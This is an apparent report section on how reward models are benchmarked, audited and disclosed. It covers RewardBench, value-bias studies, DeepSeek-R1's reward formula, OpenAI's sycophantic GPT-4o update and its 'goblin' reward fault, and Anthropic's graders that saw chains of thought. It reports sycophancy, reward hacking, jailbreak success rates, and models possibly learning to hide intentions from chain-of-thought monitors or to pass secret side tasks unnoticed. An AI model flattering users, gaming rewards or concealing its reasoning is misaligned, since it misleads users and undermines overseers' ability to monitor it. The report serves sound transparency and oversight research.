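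The best open model at the time, ArmoRM, scored 89.0. It got 96.9% on ordinary chat but 76.8% on the harder chat items, many of which pair a good reply with a polished one that answers a slightly different question. Leading models soon scored above 95%, according to *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025).

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results when the models were used to train a policy. One possible explanation is that developers had begun to tune their reward models to the benchmark.

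### RewardBench 2 and the policies trained on its winners

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that real users had put to chatbots. In five of the six categories, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1.

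| Category | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot false statements | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Notice whether a reply obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Pick the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer the right choice between helping and refusing | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer a reply that stays on the question | 98.4 |
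| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers about equally | 81.2 |

The Ties category is a clever addition that tests reward models on questions with several right answers. Red and green are both correct answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, but a reward model that scores red much higher than the other colours would train the policy to say red every time. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must be larger than the spread among the right answers.

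Malik and colleagues then tested in two ways whether the scores had predictive value. In the simpler test, an open 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers to each question in a set of standard benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models chose one answer per question. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it chose.

In the other test, which is closer to RLHF, they trained the same language model against 17 reward models, with $\beta$ at 0.05. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A comparison version, trained directly on preference data without a reward model, reached 60.3. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies at about that level, so once a reward model was reasonably good, a better score made almost no difference. Results fell sharply when the reward model and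 the policy started from different language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models didn't improve the policy at all.

So a low score is a useful warning, but readers can infer little about the policy from a high score unless they also know which language models the policy and the reward model started from. A company that discloses a benchmark score for its reward model should also name those starting models. The experiment was limited to one small policy and to reward models that split text into tokens in the same way, but the researchers found the same weakness in other reward model benchmarks.

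Comparing scores from different papers also requires care. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 but leaves out the Ties category because it doesn't suit the method under test, then sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 items for developing that method. Its results therefore come from 1,263 items and don't belong in the same column as the 84.1.

### Audits for values and group bias

Both benchmarks are clear because their questions have right answers. This makes them poor tests for concerns about whose preferences count, where people disagree and nobody is simply wrong. Several groups have therefore studied what reward models favour when a question has no right answer.

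The most direct method is to ask a question and score every possible reply. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary, which meant about 128,000 or 256,000 replies depending on the model. Two models from the same developer gave quite different answers, with one putting "love" near the top and the other preferring "freedom".

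They then compared the ten models with EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people have voted on which of two things they rank higher, from gravity to sliced bread. The models' rankings of more than 7,000 items agreed only moderately with the public's, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement). The models agreed more with each other, at 0.55, but not nearly enough to be interchangeable. The most worrying gap was for "Black people", which voters ranked about 203rd and the models, on average, 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of safety training. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in hateful replies that workers reject, a reward model can learn to give the names themselves lower scores.

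The website's voters are not a representative sample, and a one-word reply is an unusual thing to score with a reward model. These limitations do not easily account for the size of the gap, though, and no RewardBench score would have revealed it.

Elle used opinion surveys instead. The data cover 493 questions put to Americans from 60 groups, defined by features such as age, income, religion and party. Seven open reward models scored the possible answers to each question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close these came to each group's real answers. The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made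 little difference.

This result needs a caveat because the scale of a reward model's scores is partly arbitrary. The formula turns a 0.03-point difference between two answers into a split of about 51–49, and a 3-point difference into 95–5. A reward model with closely bunched scores will therefore look like a divided population and match the most divided groups, whatever they believe. Groups with more extreme political views did score poorly in the study, but some of the pattern may reflect bunched scores rather than a preference for anyone's opinions. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, from reward models that were already getting old.

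*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average scores across demographic groups for eight of the top reward models on RewardBench. All eight showed differences far too large to be due to chance. The models with the best benchmark scores tended to have the smallest gaps, though eight models are too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern held up, it would be good news, because developers already have strong reasons to improve accuracy.

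### Where the values come from

The reward model that preferred "love" came from Gemma, Google's family of open language models, while the one that preferred "freedom" came from Meta's Llama. In the most informative of these studies, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was a coincidence.

Ten reward models were given 54 versions of the question, and their answers were sorted using word lists from psychology. Llama-based models consistently ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The original language models showed the same difference before they were turned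 into reward models.

To rule out other explanations, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. For scale, OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, though each prompt could yield several.

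These experiments used small models and tested only two kinds of value, and more data did help. But they show that the presumption Lambert and colleagues identified in 2023 is false. Two companies could hire the same workers, give them the same instructions, fit the same formula to the same judgements, and still end up with reward models that give high scores to different things.

They also make the first item on the 2023 list more important than it looked. Casper and colleagues wanted details of pretraining because a policy inherits biases from it, but the reward model meant to correct those biases can inherit them too. Naming the model that a reward model was built from is easy, and it is informative if that model is open. If it is a company's own unreleased language model, outsiders learn almost nothing from the name alone and would need to know about the training data or see test results.

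### Testing substitutes

Every reward model in these audits was open. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots rarely release the reward models they train their products on, so outsiders study substitutes, mostly small ones built by academics and lesser-known firms from public data. Some larger labs have released reward models. NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released several with RewardBench 2. Christian and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they wrote in early 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit lab had released one, since NVIDIA's was already available.

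RewardBench 2 does include some finished commercial chatbots, which it tests as judges of replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. But nobody outside the companies knows how closely the chatbots' judgements resemble the rewards used to train them.

The substitutes can show that a type of fault is possible and how to look for it, but not whether a particular company's reward model has it. The low agreement among open models is a reason not to guess. A company with far more preference data than the academics might have trained away the inherited differences or added others.

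A company could let outsiders test its reward model without publishing it. The comparison with EloEverything needs one score for each of about 7,500 short replies. An auditor could request these scores through a private interface, and they would hardly be enough for a rival to copy the model. RewardBench 2 needs a similar number. Its questions are public, so a company could train on them, and an auditor would do better to write new ones in the same style. The auditor could then put the same questions to the finished chatbot to see which of the reward model's preferences remained after training, which no study of substitute models can establish.

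## DeepSeek-R1 and open models that publish their reward functions

Some developers have described their rewards in enough detail for outsiders to check parts of them. One of the fullest accounts is of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Anyone can download its parameters.

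DeepSeek described the training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), when it released the model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account with a long supplement, appeared in *Nature* that September and is far more useful to an overseer.

### The reward at each stage

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It then trained R1 in four stages. Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only been pretrained.

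| Model and stage | Training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning | Accuracy and format |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitation of a few thousand worked examples | None |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | Accuracy, format and language consistency |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | None |
| R1, stage 4 | 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning | As in stage 2, with helpfulness and safety added for the last 400 steps |

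The accuracy reward for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, it depends on whether the code passes software tests. The model earns the format reward by putting its reasoning between two fixed markers. The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

In stage 4 the rewards combine like this:

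$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{model}}$ is the score from either the helpfulness or the safety reward model, depending on the prompt's dataset. Guo and colleagues wrote the formula for a mixed batch of prompts, so presumably a mathematics problem gets the reasoning term and a request for a poem gets the general one.

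Every component has a weight of 1, so a reader can work out some of the trade-offs. Leaving format aside, a correct answer with 70% of its reasoning in the right language earns 1.7, while a wrong answer with all its reasoning in the right language earns 1. Language alone can therefore never make a correct mathematics answer score below a wrong one. A reader can't do the same calculation for general requests, because the formula doesn't give the range of the reward models' scores.

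The settings matter as well as the formula. In stage 2, DeepSeek set $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed R1's movement away from its starting point but didn't keep it close to that point. A reader who knew only the value of $\beta$ would probably have assumed that it did.

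Graders also influenced stage 3, which had no reward. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. To check them, it applied fixed rules or used DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chatbot, to compare each answer with the reference. It also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This filtering affected what R1 learned, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

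### Where the preferences came from

The *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper shows that DeepSeek-V3 compared the replies for the helpfulness reward model. In January, DeepSeek had written that it used reward models "to capture human preferences in complex and nuanced scenarios", which a reader would naturally have taken to mean that paid workers compared the replies.

The team gave DeepSeek-V3 a user's request and two replies, and asked which reply was better. It asked four times for each pair, changing the order at random because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first. The team then averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure that chosen and rejected replies had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

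The supplement to the *Nature* article includes the judge's instructions. DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two replies, then consider how helpful, relevant and concise they were. Publishing these instructions is in some ways better than the usual disclosure about human workers, which the 2023 list asks for. Because DeepSeek-V3 is public, an outsider can give new pairs of replies to the same judge with the same instructions, which isn't possible with a company's former workers.

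The instructions follow the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' replies. During stage 4, R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Arena-Hard uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, so the result isn't circular. But DeepSeek had trained R1 on rewards from a judge with much the same instructions, which is a reason to discount the gain somewhat, and the preprint gave readers no such reason.

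For safety, the team collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines. The article doesn't identify who or what did the labelling. The safety model scores one reply at a time, including its chain of thought, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer. Scoring the chain of thought for safety could make it less reliable for detecting a model's bad intentions, because the model might learn to keep alarming text out of its reasoning without behaving any better.

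Even with these details, nobody outside DeepSeek can say which responses the two reward models score highly. Guo and colleagues say that the helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1 plus a layer that outputs a score, but they don't say which parameters it started from. This omission matters because Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their starting models. An outsider could build a rough copy of the helpfulness model by following the recipe with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, but would have to use different prompts. The safety model would be much harder to copy because its labels are private.

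### Why the preference reward lasted only 400 steps

Guo and colleagues used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps because they found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the supplement shows one such run, in which the helpfulness score rose over about 700 steps while the model solved fewer problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

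This is good evidence that the extra training did harm, but weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense, because a model can also lose programming skill by training on something else. To tell these explanations apart, the team could have asked people to compare early and late replies to the same general requests. If the reward model scored the later replies higher but people liked them less, that would show the model exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

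The limit is still one of the most useful facts in the article, because an auditor with the training logs could check it by looking for preference scores before step 1,300. A regulator could also ask other companies how long they train against a learned reward and what they saw when they trained longer.

### What changed between January and September

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story reprinted in *Scientific American*. After referees commented, the team described the model in less humanlike terms and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks without a norm of sharing much of this process.

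The preprint had already described the accuracy, format and language rewards, and reported that DeepSeek summed the accuracy and language rewards. It did not give the size of the preference data, the formula for the last stage or the 400-step limit. It reported that the language reward had slightly lowered performance in an experiment, but gave no figures. The referees may not have asked for all these additions, which came about eight months after the model's release. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone.

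The *Nature* version also added a safety report, which shows why it is risky to infer too much from a published reward. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe replies to 25.2% of dangerous questions. When testers added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training, the figure rose to 85.9%, compared with 36.4% for R1's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. An external filter reduced R1's figure to 4.3%, but people who download the model and run it themselves don't get the filter automatically. The published formula gave readers no reason to expect that R1, which was trained with a safety reward, would do so much worse than V3.

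At least one useful detail in the preprint is missing from the corresponding passage in the supplement. In the preprint, DeepSeek explained that R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, mainly because safety training had made it refuse some questions. DeepSeek said R1 could otherwise have scored over 70%. The new article does include R1's score after each stage, which fell from 66.9 to 63.7 during stage 4, but a reader needs both versions to connect the fall to the safety reward.

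### A check: predicting mixed-language reasoning

Mixed-language reasoning is a good test of whether a published reward helps an auditor predict behaviour. R1-Zero's reward depended on the answer and the markers around the reasoning, not on the language of the reasoning. Its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. An auditor who knew both facts could have predicted that the model would switch between the two languages, which it did, sometimes within a single chain of thought.

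The auditor could also have predicted that a reward for language consistency would stop the drift. R1's results aren't enough to confirm this, because DeepSeek also translated the reasoning in its stage 1 examples into the language of the question and filtered out mixed-language reasoning in stage 3. But the supplement describes an experiment that tests the reward more directly, in which the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Consistency held steady with the reward and gradually got worse without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. The team showed this drop on a graph but didn't state its size in the text, and it didn't report the corresponding drop for the full-sized R1.

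The published formula suggests one reason why the language reward might lower programming scores. DeepSeek used GRPO, which measures each answer's reward in standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose R1 writes 16 answers to an easy question, all of them correct and properly formatted. Eight are entirely in the right language and eight are 98% in it. Their rewards differ only by 0.02 for language, but GRPO's scaling puts each answer about one standard deviation from the average. On a question where half the answers are right and language makes no difference, each answer is also about one standard deviation from the average. A trivial lapse in language can therefore affect training as much as a wrong answer. Without the language reward, the easy question would have had no effect on training. This explanation for the lower programming scores is a guess, but an outsider with the training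 code could test it.

The supplement also lets readers predict where the remedy would fail. All the questions used in reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, so DeepSeek never rewarded R1 for consistency in other languages, such as Portuguese. Guo and colleagues report that R1 may reason and reply in English when a user writes in a third language. They suspect that the base model's training text is the cause, which is also plausible.

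All of these predictions are easier with hindsight. A real audit would have to write them down before testing the model.

### What outsiders can rerun

The R1 recipe was clear enough for other groups to imitate. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of their attempts, describes accuracy rewards of 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. Choosing 0 or −1 makes no difference when accuracy is the only reward, because GRPO rescales the rewards. When another reward is added, using −1 doubles the influence of accuracy. The survey also cites a study in which a well-designed prompt was enough for models to learn the desired format without a format reward, which suggests that the format reward might be unnecessary. These attempts tested the general method but didn't reproduce DeepSeek's training run.

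One obstacle is that DeepSeek has kept its full training data private. It released the parameters of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, code for running them, and samples of the data. The supplement to the *Nature* article gives the number of prompts of each kind, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post, complains that the article's main text says too little about training data. The supplement answers some of this complaint.

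R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. Guo and colleagues say this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the supplement lists about 88,000 reasoning questions. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a different dataset for R1-Zero, but outsiders can't check without the prompts.

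The base model matters too, so the same reward formula can produce very different models. Early on, the team tried pure reinforcement learning on two smaller models and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data may have included other companies' model outputs from the web, which could have made it better at guessing answers before it received any reward.

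The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases much more. In 2024 it published Tülu 3, an open recipe for training after pretraining, and used it for its OLMo 2 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers the next generation and has separate chapters on a reasoning model, a chatbot, and a version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, much like R1-Zero. Ai2 released the training data and code for these models as well as the parameters.

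Olmo 3 has less need for a preference reward model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that both main versions go through direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An auditor would therefore examine the pairs. Ai2 has also released reward models with RewardBench 2.

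| Task for an outsider | DeepSeek-R1 | Ai2's open models |
|---|---|---|
| Test the finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Run the original graders on new replies | No, but can rebuild the simple rules | Yes |
| Search the training prompts for benchmark questions | Samples only | Yes |
| Examine the preference pairs | No | Yes |
| Change one reward and repeat the training | Only as an approximation | Yes, with enough computing power |

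*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU hours on a supercomputer just to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3 and filter its prompts. The filtering removed prompts that the model already answered correctly too often to learn from. Outsiders who have the finished data can skip this work, which is a good practical reason to release the data as well as a description of how to make it.

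*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers repeated OLMo 2's later training with Ai2's public code. It includes a rule that a reply that doesn't finish properly gets a reward of 0, even if its answer is correct. The rule therefore favours replies that end before the model runs out of space. A formula could easily omit this rule, and an auditor who had only the words "reward for correct answers" wouldn't know about it.

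In the rerun, the researchers also found that the version of the code they used averaged the training loss by default at one stage. Ai2's public log of an OLMo 2 run showed that Ai2 had summed it instead. Even a complete code release may not match what the developer ran, so logs are worth asking for too.

### Disclosure in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek, at least, is becoming less open about rewards. The report gives many engineering details, including the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and a remedy for unstable training. Its post-training section describes the method, much of which DeepSeek carried over from V3.2, but gives no reward formula, no count of preference data and no equivalent of the 400-step limit.

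The method has also become harder to document. For tasks without a fixed check, DeepSeek now uses the policy itself, rather than a separate reward model, to grade replies against rubrics, and trains it to judge and answer at the same time. The grader therefore changes throughout training, so an auditor would need the rubrics and saved copies of the policy from several points in the run to examine it. DeepSeek says the approach gives highly robust scores and needs few human annotations, but the section includes no test of this. In 2025 its researchers warned that a policy is more likely to exploit a reward that comes from a model than one that comes from fixed rules. A graph like the one from R1, with the grader's scores next to an independent measure, would show whether they have solved this problem.

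DeepSeek then trains a single student to match its specialist models, using this formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is that specialist's weight and $N$ is the number of specialists. The report says the weights typically depend on how important each specialist is, but it doesn't list the weights or the specialists' rewards. It also says that different reasoning modes had different length penalties, but doesn't give their values.

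It is fairest to compare the V4 report with the January 2025 preprint, since neither had been through *Nature*'s peer review. Even the preprint named each simple reward and described how DeepSeek combined two of them. One company's reports can't establish an industry trend, and Ai2 has moved in the other direction. But the contrast does show how quickly a technical report goes out of date, since someone who relied on the *Nature* article to understand DeepSeek's current models would look for reward models that the company has stopped using.

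Closed developers disclose even less about the reward. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives only the aim of the later training, to make the model follow the company's constitution. The constitution describes how the model should behave in far more depth than DeepSeek's account of R1 does, and an auditor can use it to judge whether a reply is what Anthropic wanted. But the card leaves out which graders Anthropic used, how it combined their scores and how long it trained against them. If Opus 5 started to mix languages in its reasoning, an outsider could report the fault but would have no published reward to check for the cause.

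## Reward faults that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed afterwards

Closed developers sometimes describe part of a reward, usually because something went wrong with it. OpenAI did so in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and again in April 2026, after its models had kept mentioning goblins for months. That spring, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that graders had seen chains of thought that the companies meant to hide from them. Users had noticed the flattery and the goblins, but they couldn't have traced either to its cause because the rewards were private.

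### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

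OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes only as something it generally used in training. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is far more useful because it disclosed that the update had added a new reward based on those votes.

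The vote reward was one of several changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated the result. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. This can happen through rescaling if the training algorithm measures each reply's total reward in standard deviations from the average, as GRPO does. With only the primary reward, a reply that scores one standard deviation above average gets an advantage of 1. If the developer adds a second, unrelated reward with the same spread and weight, the standard deviation of the total rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the primary reward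 contributes only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, to the same reply's advantage. If the second reward is higher for flattering replies, it can also cancel a difference in the primary reward, as in the invented example of the blunt and flattering replies. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, what the primary reward was or how much weight either reward had, so outsiders can't tell which of these effects occurred.

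### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and personality, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked its safety, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases.

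No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not produced a test for use in launch decisions. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their unease because the numbers were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

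The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials by votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model to win votes. The trial would have gone well whether the model had learned to win them by being more helpful or by flattery. Only the expert testers, who used a different measure, gave a warning.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is only the company's early assessment. Retraining the model without the vote reward, to see whether the flattery disappeared, would be a stronger test. Gilbert and colleagues' white paper recommends this kind of experiment for finding out what a reward component does, but OpenAI published none. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

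OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail about what it had changed. In future it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These promises don't commit OpenAI to disclosing when it adds a reward, although the addition of a reward was the most informative fact in its account.

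### Statements of intent

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should act, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, according to OpenAI. The company's rewards also took agreement with the Model Spec into account, but in April 2025 the combined reward favoured sycophancy.

The Model Spec was still useful because anyone could compare the new GPT-4o's replies with OpenAI's own standard and see that they fell short. Without that standard, OpenAI could have defended the model as a warmer personality that some people disliked, and critics would have been arguing about taste. But someone who read the Model Spec in early April would have expected less flattery, and could not have known that a change to the reward was about to produce more.

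Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a document of the same kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes actions that go against the constitution among the harmful actions it considers. Anthropic therefore uses the constitution for more than publicity, but an overseer would still need to compare it with the reward.

A simple table could list each principle in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution beside the graders that reward it and the tests that check it. Such a table would have shown that OpenAI had no tests for sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI made a similar point when it wrote that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them.

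### The "Nerdy" reward and the goblins

The second case did much less harm, but OpenAI investigated it more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why its models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

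The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and staff looked again. They found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference but couldn't easily explain why goblins kept increasing from one model to the next.

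OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to examine replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared the rewards for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for replies to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the replies with those words. OpenAI hasn't published the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, so the strength of this preference is unknown.

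The preference needn't have been strong. Under the formula for the ideal policy, which shows how a 60–40 split among workers can turn into near certainty, adding $\Delta$ points to every reply with a certain feature multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 points multiplies the odds by about 7.4. OpenAI's settings are unknown, but a grader's slight preference for a word can make the model use it much more often.

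OpenAI tracked the creature words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both. The model had learned something closer to a general habit of mentioning goblins than a habit limited to the Nerdy character. The same formula does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. Under it, a reward that applies only to Nerdy conversations should change only those conversations.

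OpenAI found a second way for the habit to spread. It sometimes uses replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised training. Some of those replies mentioned creatures, so later training reinforced the habit even without the Nerdy reward. When staff searched the examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

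OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the model's prompt in Codex.

This is hard to document one model at a time. To understand GPT-5.5's goblins, a reader would have had to know about a reward designed for a personality that GPT-5.5 didn't offer, and which earlier models had written GPT-5.5's training examples. It would help if developers recorded where training examples came from and listed known faults in old rewards in the documentation of new models.

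The investigation also depended on some luck. "Goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count, and the personality setting split the traffic into clear groups. If the Nerdy reward had instead made the model slightly too confident about physics, users would have been less likely to notice, and OpenAI would have had much more trouble finding the cause. OpenAI says the work produced new tools for auditing models' behaviour, which may help with such cases.

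### Graders that saw the reasoning

The third fault, which users could not see, was that graders sometimes saw a model's chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI had meant to keep this reasoning out of their rewards, but found that they had sometimes failed. Developers want to be able to read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and a model may learn to hide those signs if graders see them. DeepSeek, by contrast, had graded R1's reasoning deliberately.

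Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026, in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its section on the error, Anthropic doesn't explain how staff found it.

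Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. There was some cause for concern in the results of SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The success rate on attempts with long chains of thought had risen from about 0% to about 3.8%. That is still low, and the rise doesn't by itself show that the error was responsible, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models in general.

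By August Anthropic had found more cases. The figures come from its *Risk Report* (2026), a much broader assessment of its models, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Model | Episodes affected, as reported in April 2026 | Estimate in the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Some, no figure | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 1.4% |
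| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.7% |

The two figures for Mythos Preview may not measure the same thing, since the August estimates are for affected episodes that Anthropic actually trained on. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all such leaks were gone and then found others. thezvi therefore treats the new estimates as lower bounds, which seems sensible. He also reports that Anthropic now thinks the leaks substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, a firmer conclusion than it gave in April.

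The August report also describes a fault that was easier to deal with because Anthropic found it early. Anthropic had made training examples in which a model misbehaves and then admits it. A bug gave the misbehaviour full weight in training along with the admission, so the model was learning to do both. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted the training of what became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a point before it had used those examples.

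### OpenAI's version of the same fault

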